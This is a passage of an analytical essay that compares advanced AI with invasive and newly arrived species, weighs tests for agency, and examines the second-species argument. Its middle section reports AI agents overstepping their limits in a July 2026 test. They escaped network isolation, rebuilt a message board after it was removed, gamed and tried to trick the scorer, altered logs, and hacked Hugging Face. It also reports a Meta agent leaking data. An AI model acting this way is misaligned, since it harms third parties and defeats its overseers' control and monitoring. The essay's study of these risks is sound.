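*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses genetic data to show that 91% of 139 surviving species of large mammals declined in numbers. The declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of *Homo sapiens* explains this better than climate does. The study estimates that the number of large wild animals has fallen by 92 to 95% over the past 50,000 years. Many surviving species also shrank in body size. North American bison used to be 37% larger on average than they are now. Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are now at risk of extinction.

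Other species multiplied because people found them useful. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, but there are surely far more cattle today than there ever were aurochs. The wild form of at least one of the two domestic camel species is also extinct. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cites an estimate that large land mammals, counting people and their livestock, together weigh about 4.5 times as much now as before the extinctions, though the figure for the past is very uncertain. By numbers alone, cattle are among the most successful large animals in history, but people decide where they live, when they breed and when they die.

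Some wild species have recovered because people have become more tolerant of them, according to Svenning and colleagues. Since the 1960s, the number of wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800%, and the numbers of beavers and European bison by more than 16,000% each. People have also returned horses to North America and muskoxen to northern Eurasia, thousands of years after they disappeared there, and keep some of the Society Islands' tree snails alive in captivity. But people already argue about whether there are too many deer, kangaroos and wolves, and the animals have no say in the outcome.

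Large animals have fared very differently, but nearly all the survivors now depend on what people want or will tolerate. This record is a much stronger warning about disempowerment by AI than about extinction. It also shows that a newcomer's intentions can matter a great deal. People killed off the aurochs and later brought back the beaver, though they had not become more intelligent in between.

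### Rats, stoats and bird pox

Many newly arrived species have wiped out others without being especially intelligent. According to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, invasive species have contributed to the extinction of 82 species and 70 subspecies of birds since 1500. They mostly ate the birds, and less often damaged their habitats or infected them with diseases. Competition was a factor in only six cases. *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* reports that New Zealand has lost 40 to 50% of its native bird species since people arrived, and that introduced mammals caused more than half of these losses.

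Rats, cats, stoats and mongooses have done most of this damage. *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods* reports that introduced rats have harmed at least 75 species of seabirds, and it points to the same weaknesses as in the megafauna. Seabirds breed slowly and evolved on islands without mammals that could eat them. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* finds that mongooses and members of the weasel family had a remarkably strong effect on native animals, although they lived on only 11% of the islands in the study.

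Some of the newcomers that caused extinctions had no intelligence. *Prevalence and Transmission Cycle of Avian Pathogens in the Isolated Oceanic Islands* reports that avian malaria and bird pox together drove several species of Hawaiian honeycreeper to extinction. The birds had never encountered these diseases and had no immunity.

A newcomer can therefore wipe out the incumbents without being more intelligent than they are, if it does something they have no defense against. This weakens the newcomer induction as people usually state it, because many of the clearest cases of replacement have nothing to do with intelligence. But it also counts against the view that we are safe until AI surpasses us in general. An AI that was worse than people at most things could still be dangerous if it were very good at one thing they couldn't defend against, such as designing diseases.

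Most newly introduced species do little harm. Clout (2010), in *Invaders on the Wing*, notes that many never establish themselves or spread far. The most damaging ones usually do their harm on islands or other isolated land. After people brought dingoes to mainland Australia, the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil disappeared there, but both survived on Tasmania, which the dingoes never reached. *Homo sapiens* is unusual because it caused losses in the Arctic, in deserts, in rainforests and on nearly every island where it landed. People, unlike rats, can invent a new way to hunt when they meet a new kind of prey, which is probably why so many different animals had no defense against them.

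Eurasia offers a rough test of whether ability mattered. Other human species had lived among its large animals for at least 400,000 years, and hunted some of them, without causing significant extinctions. The losses began around the time *Homo sapiens* arrived. Since Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, the difference may have been more in numbers, tools and shared knowledge than in individual intelligence. Svenning and colleagues suggest that growing populations and changing cultures made *Homo sapiens* more destructive. The test is only rough because the climate was also changing during both main periods of loss in northern Eurasia.

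People also caused many extinctions without hunting the animals. According to *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*, the worst wave of bird extinctions peaked around the year 1300, at about 80 times the normal rate, when people first settled Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. The settlers had no hostility toward the birds, but they brought pigs, dogs, chickens and rats, and the rats could not have reached these islands on their own.

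## What separates an agent from a tool, and where AI falls

An *agent* is a system that pursues goals and adjusts its actions to reach them as circumstances change. A rat does this without anyone directing it, whereas a printing press does nothing unless someone runs it. AI is harder to classify because people build it for their own purposes, as they built the press, but leave some of it to work unattended. To decide whether AI is an agent, we first need a way to tell whether something is pursuing a goal or merely happens to produce a result.

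### Two tests for agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully understand its behavior as an attempt to achieve an objective, as *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains. This is useful when it helps us predict what the thing will do. Someone playing chess against a computer can't work out its next move from its code, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because that helps it win. Treating a stone rolling downhill as if it had a goal doesn't help, since we can already predict its path from gravity.

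This test measures how useful a description is, so the answer can vary with the person using it. An engineer who knows how a thermostat works can predict what it will do without mentioning goals, while a guest may find it easier to think of it as trying to keep the room at 20°C. A goal can also fit by accident. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If we look only at what the rock does, it seems ideally suited to stopping the water.

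Under their own test, an agent is a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions had different effects. The rock would stay as it was if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A company that sets a price to maximize its profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

They illustrate this with a mouse on an icy floor, with one square to its left and one to its right. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

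0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30. Suppose someone then moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the move will start going left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will keep turning right. Before the move, the two would have done equally well, so nobody could have told them apart by counting how often they got the cheese.

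The test is only fair if the system can find out about the change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on this work, objects that the test's answer can depend on how a researcher draws the diagram of causes. The method separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it chooses, but it never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Two diagrams of essentially the same situation can therefore give different answers about whether it contains an agent. The paper adds that the method is theoretical and not easy to apply in practice. The method is still a good way to make the question precise.

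### Six cases

The tests agree about some familiar things and disagree about others:

| Case | Does a goal predict it best? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not for anyone who knows the mechanism | No |
| Chess program | Yes: to win | Not until someone changes its code |
| Guided missile | Yes: to hit its target | Usually not |
| Guard dog | Yes: to keep strangers away | Yes, once it has learned |
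| Company | Yes: to make a profit | Yes |
| Current AI agent | Yes: to complete its task | Often, within a task |

Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. A guided missile has the same limitation. It follows an aircraft that turns, so we can predict its path well from its goal, but if a mechanic reversed its fin controls, it would steer away from the aircraft unless its designers had added a way to detect the fault. A conventional chess program would go on protecting its king under new rules that rewarded losing it, until a programmer updated the program. By contrast, a guard dog that was locked in a shed whenever it barked at strangers would probably bark less.

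The thermostat and its designers together do pass the causal test, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They say the same of AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process would adapt to a change in the world, but the finished system usually wouldn't, because developers freeze what it has learned.

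That was a reasonable description in 2022, but it fits current AI agents less well. An AI agent is now typically a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program, then reads the result and uses it to choose the next action. If a command stops working, the agent can read the error message and try another. It can therefore pass the causal test within a single task even though its training is over, at least for changes that show up in what it reads.

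Guard dogs and companies pass both tests, and humanity has survived them. AI would belong with the newly arrived intelligent species only if it also shared whatever made them dangerous.

### The features that made newcomers dangerous

Agency comes in several parts, and a system can have some of them without the rest. The physicist Anthony Aguirre separates three properties of AI: autonomy, meaning independence of action, generality, meaning breadth, and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that a system can be highly capable but narrow, or general but in constant need of supervision. A comparison with animals and other human species needs a somewhat longer list:

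- *Goals that the user didn't set.* The incumbents had no say in what the newcomers wanted. It is harder to say what this means for a machine. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* asks how a tool that someone orders to reach a goal differs from an agent that someone programs with the same goal. Since people set the goals of both, a better question is whether the system also pursues things that nobody asked it to.
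- *Persistence.* The newcomers kept going for generations, so even small yearly losses, as in the mammoth example, could finish off an incumbent.
- *Planning.* This probably helps to explain why *Homo sapiens* did damage in so many environments, but rats, wolf snails and bird pox needed little planning or none.
- *Self-copying.* Nearly all the newcomers multiplied without anyone's help, and in Kolodny and Feldman's model greater numbers alone were enough to replace the Neanderthals.
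- *Resistance to correction.* People can hide and fight back when someone tries to stop them. The wolf snail didn't need to, because nobody had a practical way to remove it once it had spread. The incumbents were equally helpless in both cases.
- *Use of the same resources.* Competition for food may have mattered for the Neanderthals, but it was a factor in few of the bird extinctions and can't explain the worst losses of large mammals.

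These features usually occurred together in the same animals, so any ranking of them is rough. But in almost every case, from bird pox to *Homo sapiens*, the newcomer made copies of itself and the incumbents could not stop it. Far fewer newcomers could plan, though they include the ones that spread most widely. An AI system that made brilliant plans and handed them to a person would have little in common with newcomers such as the rat, whereas a system that was not very clever would have more if it copied itself from computer to computer and resisted removal.

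### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

People were arguing about whether AI could stay a tool long before there were capable AI agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility that an AI could be very intelligent without being an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which he said was far more intelligent than he was at planning routes. Google Maps shows a route, and the user decides whether to take it.

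*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's distinction between tool AI and agent AI, which differ only in the last step. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Suppose someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds that it could do so either by killing everyone or by curing all diseases. A tool would show the user both plans, and the user could reject the first.

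Yudkowsky replied that making such a system safe would still require much of the research Karnofsky hoped to avoid. People can reject a bad plan only if they can recognize it as bad. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but a doctor reading a plan for a new cancer treatment, with thousands of steps and some chemistry nobody has seen before, may have to trust it or do without it.

A system can also cause trouble through its answers alone. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern mentions that an AI that only answers questions might manipulate people into asking easier ones, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Gwern also sees pressure to turn tools into agents. A trading program that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose money to one that didn't. Anyone can turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent by connecting its output to something that acts on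 it, and companies will often have a good reason to do so.

Advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than one giant tool or one giant agent. Drexler (2019) describes it this way in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objecting that people who study superintelligence have usually imagined a single mind, modeled on an idealized human decision maker. Such services might do everything an agent could do while each had only a narrow task, though someone would still have to check what they did in combination.

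### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most influential recent case for treating AI as a tool. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". Their view is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation about how to treat AI, so one part could be wrong even if another is right.

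Their argument doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they say that AI has its effects when people deploy it, and that laws, institutions and organizations can shape what happens at that stage. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI systems without first achieving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". (They admit in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself repeatedly.)

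If they are right, AI could pass both tests for agency and still belong with past technologies for practical purposes, because people would keep the protections that matter most. The argument about slow change is weaker support for this conclusion. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that gradual effects make AI continuous with past technologies, and that this continuity makes it normal. The newcomer record supports this complaint, since *Homo sapiens* often took thousands of years to replace the incumbents. Slow change gives incumbents more time, but it doesn't show that the newcomer is a tool.

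The case for control is stronger, and one can accept it without the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap. The question is then whether people can build controls that work against a system that looks for ways around them, and whether people will use those controls.

Aguirre thinks AI could become either a tool or something like a new species. He calls a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence a "second species", and says that people couldn't control one that far surpassed them. But he thinks people can get most of AI's benefits from "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three. It could be brilliant at designing drugs, for example, without running a company. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to impose strict liability on anyone who develops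 the dangerous combination. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has likewise proposed building AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act.

They all want people to keep AI under control but disagree about how hard that will be. Narayanan and Kapoor think keeping control requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Aguirre thinks companies are already heading for the dangerous combination because it is worth so much to them.

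### AI agents in use

When Aguirre was writing in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other abilities of AI systems, and companies were spending heavily to change that. People also didn't always use the more capable systems available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

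People also disagree about how much the agents can do. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper that recommends measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. An agent that completes a job nine times out of ten may be useless for running a payroll, even if it is impressive in a demonstration. In May, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned one demonstration in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and stressed the need for independent evaluation.

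An unreliable agent can still do things nobody wanted. Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, reports that an AI agent at Meta posted an analysis of company and user data on an internal forum without authorization, causing a serious security incident. That was a single act, but four months later OpenAI's agents worked for days on something nobody had asked them to do.

### The Hugging Face incident

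In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. For these tests it had removed some of the safeguards used in its public products, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents got online anyway, communicated through unauthorized channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

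OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (The investigators studied how the agents behaved, mostly over a single week. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm its own report.)

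The agents were most persistent on the tasks they had the least chance of solving. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks on the message board, compared with about 22% if the agents had discussed all the tasks equally.

Nobody deliberately ran the causal test on these agents, but two episodes come close. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage by removing exposed passwords and rebuilding the software through which agents had been communicating. This also erased an earlier message board. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. The agents that found the new route may not have been the ones that lost the old one, so the episode is better evidence about the group than about any single agent.

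In the other episode, which concerned the scoring, many agents had already found the right answers by cheating but kept going. They had read in a published description of the test that a correct answer counted only if the agent had found it by the intended method. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the agents gained nothing. But a program following a fixed routine would have submitted the answer and stopped, whereas these agents acted on what they expected their actions to achieve, which is what Kenton and colleagues' test is meant to detect.

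### Goal pursuit or a faulty product?

One interpretation is that the agents pursued a goal far beyond what anyone had authorized. OpenAI accepts this in part. It says the agents were cheating to get a better score, refused to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, and adopted goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University says the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a cyber operation carried out by a language model. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot.

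Others see a faulty product in a badly secured test. The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that people chose to switch off the safeguards and that the AI followed its instructions. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that the company neglected basic engineering. She says it benefits from claiming "autonomy or intent" where there is none, because the claim excuses its mistakes and makes its products look powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the study of industrial disasters, where it means a failure that people should expect in a complex system.

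There is good evidence of poor security, much of it from OpenAI. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold.

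But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not what they did afterward. If a guard dog escapes through an open gate and kills a neighbor's sheep, the owner is to blame for the gate, but the dog still attacked the sheep. Cools is right that OpenAI told the agents to find complicated ways of attacking software. But some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Khlaaf's criticism of OpenAI doesn't depend on her claim that the agents had no autonomy. That claim is hard to reconcile with the agents finding a new way out after OpenAI closed the old one.

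The goal interpretation also does not require malice. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The incident is mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They wrote that risks arise from deploying AI, not developing it, but most of the harm here came from a model its developer was still testing. However, the hundredfold drop suggests that fairly ordinary controls can help a great deal, as they predicted. The drop also means that the same model can behave more like a tool or more like an agent depending on how people set it up, so we can't settle premise 3 of either induction by examining the model alone.

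### Comparing the agents with the newcomers

The July agents had some of the newcomers' features and lacked others. They were persistent, could plan over several days, and divided work among themselves. Their goals are harder to classify, because OpenAI had given them the goal of passing a test, but some also adopted goals from other agents that OpenAI had not given them.

The AIs resisted correction only to a limited extent. They got around technical barriers, and some tried to alter the records of their actions, mainly to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They also used computers and passwords that belonged to others, but they weren't competing with people for anything people need to live.

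The agents differed most clearly from newly arrived species in how their numbers grew. Their group grew because agents that OpenAI was already running found the message board and joined. To spread as the wolf snails did, the agents would have had to make working copies of themselves and keep them running on computers that OpenAI didn't control. OpenAI didn't notice what was going on until July 19, eleven days after the agents had regained access to the internet. It then began shutting down the tests they were running in.

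## The second-species argument, premise by premise

OpenAI could end the July incident by shutting down its own tests. People who compare AI to a newly arrived species mostly worry about later systems that are more capable than any person and that nobody could shut down. Their reasoning is called the *second-species argument*. It holds that advanced AI would be like a second, more powerful species, and that this is dangerous for humans. The argument usually starts from a single case, the power that humans have over the other animals alive today, and explains that power by human intelligence, so it doesn't need Alexander's dozen successions. With hardly any cases to dispute, a critic has to challenge the explanation.

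### From Butler's horses to Russell's gorillas

The comparison goes back to 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and that people would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler evidently expected the machines to keep people rather than kill them. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote him as an early example in *The Selfish Machine?*.

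Recent writers prefer apes as their example. In 2015 Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals hadn't switched humanity off, since they had reasons to. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent AI would be much better at this. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him along with several others. Stuart Russell's version (2019) is the *gorilla problem*, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, has argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, and that merging with AI is probably the best outcome people can hope for. Yudkowsky used chimpanzees in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, and *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites that reply as a typical case.

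The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument and gave one of its most careful statements in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He worried that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had reservations about the comparison from the start, calling the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In a 2024 essay, he reduces the second-species argument to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second and more powerful species, and one conclusion, "That's scary". He likes it as an *intuition pump*, an example that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it.

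### The steps, and where they stop

With the missing steps put back, the argument runs:

1. Humans control the fate of other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those systems will have aims of their own, which conflict with what people want.
4. So control over humanity's future will pass to those systems.

Ngo, who named the argument, splits the step about aims into two claims: that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and that these goals will conflict with ours. He also ranks his confidence in each of his claims, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AIs, and next that AIs with conflicting goals would gain control. He is less sure that the goals would conflict, and least sure that the AIs would have large-scale goals.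 His main doubts are therefore about what AIs would want. Gorillas would have had little reason for such doubts about the first humans, because every animal they knew wanted food and territory.

The conclusion is that humans lose control, as gorillas have, not that they die out. In Carlsmith's own six-premise argument, the fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, and the sixth is that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates these two claims. The sixth premise doesn't require extinction, and Carlsmith doesn't assume humans ought to keep power forever. He is concerned with AI systems that take power after people have lost control of them.

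Getting from lost control to extinction requires the further premise that what the AIs do with their control will kill everyone. This could be true even if the AIs weren't hostile. Settlers in Hawaii and New Zealand, for example, brought rats that drove some bird species extinct, without any hostility toward the birds. The premise could be false if AIs had some use for people or simply tolerated them. The gorilla comparison doesn't help us decide, because people have treated different animals so differently.

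### From intelligence to control

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. So there is no general rule that the more intelligent of two species controls the other. Only humans have gained this kind of control, and only in part. Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that people have eradicated just one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

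A defender can argue more narrowly that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees haven't. This fits all the animal cases, but it makes the gorilla comparison less useful. Humans and advanced AI would both be above the threshold, so we can't learn what would happen between them from cases where one side was below it. We would have to look at other human species, where nobody has shown that greater intelligence decided the outcome, or at meetings between human societies.

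It also matters what the threshold consists of. Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that a single human with no help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Henrich attributes human success to people's unusual ability to learn from one another. Useful knowledge therefore builds up over generations until a group knows far more than any member could have worked out alone.

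The writer Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses this view against the ape comparison. He thinks modern humans are set apart by symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Both were steps from nothing to something, which can't be repeated. Chimpanzees have no physics, but people can already predict the motion of the planets, so an AI could only have *better* physics. People can also reason about a future AI using economics, game theory and the theory of computation, while chimpanzees can't reason about human politics. On this view, however clever AI becomes, its relation to us won't be like ours to chimpanzees.

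Vinding's illustration is chess, where the Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A human beginner has a rating of about 300, the best human ever reached 2882, and by some estimates a perfect player would have about 3600. Most of the distance from beginner to perfection therefore lies within the human range. But if the best human played the perfect player, the formula gives the human an expected score per game of only

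1 / (1 + 10^((3600 − 2882)/400)) ≈ 0.016,

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The gap is small by Vinding's measure and still large enough to lose nearly every game. The human would also understand the rules perfectly well while losing. An AI might not need to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees to get its way. (In chess, though, both sides start with the same pieces. In a real conflict people would begin with the factories, the power stations and the police.)

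### Who would hold the culture

If human power comes from accumulated culture, the second premise needs rewording too. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is already far better than any person at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. An AI would have to be better than people at the activities that give people power, and most of these would require it to draw on what people have already learned.

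Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so these models start with much of the culture that people took thousands of years to build. They might also add to it faster. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) estimates that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. An AI that could use all of that advantage would do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking in a second. Like Steinhardt, Hendrycks expects AIs to work together in far larger groups than people can.

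But an AI that learns from human books doesn't take them away from humans, whereas two parties with opposing aims can't both control a machine such as a power station. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding asks us to imagine that everybody wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy, because so much of what people can achieve depends on equipment. He concludes that more thinking ability would speed up growth less than many people expect.

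For the second-species argument, this means power would pass to AI only if people handed over the equipment or lost control of it. That may not be much of a safeguard, because people could hand over power without the AI seizing anything. In the scenario Hendrycks considers most realistic, companies let AI make more and more decisions because it makes them faster and more cheaply, and they stop checking after months without a mistake. Eventually they give their AIs bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

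The emphasis on culture also changes what we should fear. Humans came to dominate other animals because a large population shared what its members learned over a long time, not because one exceptionally clever ape outwitted the rest. Vinding complains that the chimpanzee comparison makes people expect a single machine to become dominant suddenly. If human history is the precedent, it would make more sense to worry about many AI systems that share knowledge and equipment.

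### Gorillas did not build humans

The biggest difference between the two cases is in the premise about aims. Gorillas and chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, but people will be able to control much of the process that produces AI. Carlsmith makes this point about the comparison with chimpanzees and again about the comparison with arriving aliens, where he writes that "we get to build the aliens in question". Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behavior to reward. They test the result and can go back to an earlier version if they don't like it. No incumbent in the newcomer record could do any of these things.

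People who find this reassuring often add that selfishness and the desire to dominate are products of evolution. Boudry and Friederich attribute this view to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who see no reason why a machine that didn't evolve should have such drives. Ngo takes the point seriously. He thinks people succeeded because of a relentless drive to survive as well as their intelligence, and he admits that his own claims about AI goals may assume too much resemblance to humans. (He adds that it is unclear how else to reason about a generally intelligent system.)

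One answer is that AI doesn't need an inherited drive. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so systems with very different goals could all seek survival and power. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry objects that this depends on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. A system might work out that staying switched on would help it and still not act on that.

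Another answer is that developers don't fully control the aims they produce. Hendrycks gives the example of people who reward an AI for telling the truth. They can only reward it for what they *believe* is true, so once the AI knows more than they do, the reward goes to the answers they expect to hear. Up to that point, an AI that cared about the truth and one that cared about approval would have behaved the same way, so nobody could have told which one the training had produced. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they invented contraception. Carlsmith finds comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" for this reason, and leaves open whether human control over the process will be enough to get the results people want.

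The objection from design is good, but it doesn't refute the premise. The makers of AI have an influence over it that gorillas never had over humans, so the argument now depends on how skillfully they use that influence.

### Competition and breeding

Hendrycks argues that even skillful makers could lose this influence, because competition would decide which AIs survive. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since they differ from each other, build on earlier versions, and win or lose customers.

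Hendrycks thinks selection of this kind favors selfish systems, meaning ones that behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so on average it will do better. An AI that has become hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks sees chess as an early example of the trade-off between performance and human understanding. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is stronger and can play other games, but people understand much less about how it chooses its moves.

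A small advantage would be enough. Suppose 1% of the AI systems in use have weak constraints, and that because they are slightly more useful, their number grows by 5% per generation compared with the rest. After 100 generations the ratio of weakly constrained systems to the others is

1.05¹⁰⁰ / 99 ≈ 1.33,

which means they make up about 57% of the total, even if nobody wanted this to happen.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI, but point out that they also apply to dog breeding. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, which has produced mostly meek and obedient animals. Hendrycks takes his examples of selfishness, such as lions that kill the cubs of other males, from selection that nobody directed. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance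 in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference determines which traits we should expect.

In the example above, suppose buyers and regulators find and withdraw 10% of the weakly constrained systems in each generation. The ratio of these systems to the others then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 per generation, and after 100 generations only about one system in 28,000 is weakly constrained. To stop them from spreading, people would have to remove just under 5% per generation. Whether competition makes AI more dangerous therefore depends on whether people notice a dangerous trait and penalize it by more than the advantage it gives.

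Competition has favored safety in some industries. Boudry and Friederich mention aviation, where airlines compete on safety, and where the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. But airline passengers avoid dangerous airlines because they would be risking their own lives, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI could fall on people who never bought it. Nuclear power, their other example, is closer to AI because a reactor endangers its neighbors as well as its customers, and protecting those neighbors took strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than either industry, because it has so many uses and its makers don't understand how it works inside. They reply that breeders didn't understand heredity for most of history and still got good results, apart from surprises such as poisonous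 potatoes. That comparison leaves out the risk to third parties, since a poisonous potato harms only the people who eat it.

A dog also can't work out what its breeder is looking for, but a sufficiently capable AI might, and could then hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception can't explain where the aims came from. This reply works against Hendrycks' claim that evolution would gradually produce selfish aims. It is weaker against the second-species argument as a whole, because faulty training could give an AI an unwanted aim, and instrumental convergence could give it a reason to hide almost any such aim. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper.

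They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if people lost control of their breeding. AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would have "gone feral", like escaped livestock. Writing in Quillette, Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since made much the same distinction between AIs that people breed and AIs that evolve in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it reaches human intelligence, and the damage done by rats and bird pox supports this warning. Boudry thinks we are further from that situation than they suggest.

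### Agents that people have lived with

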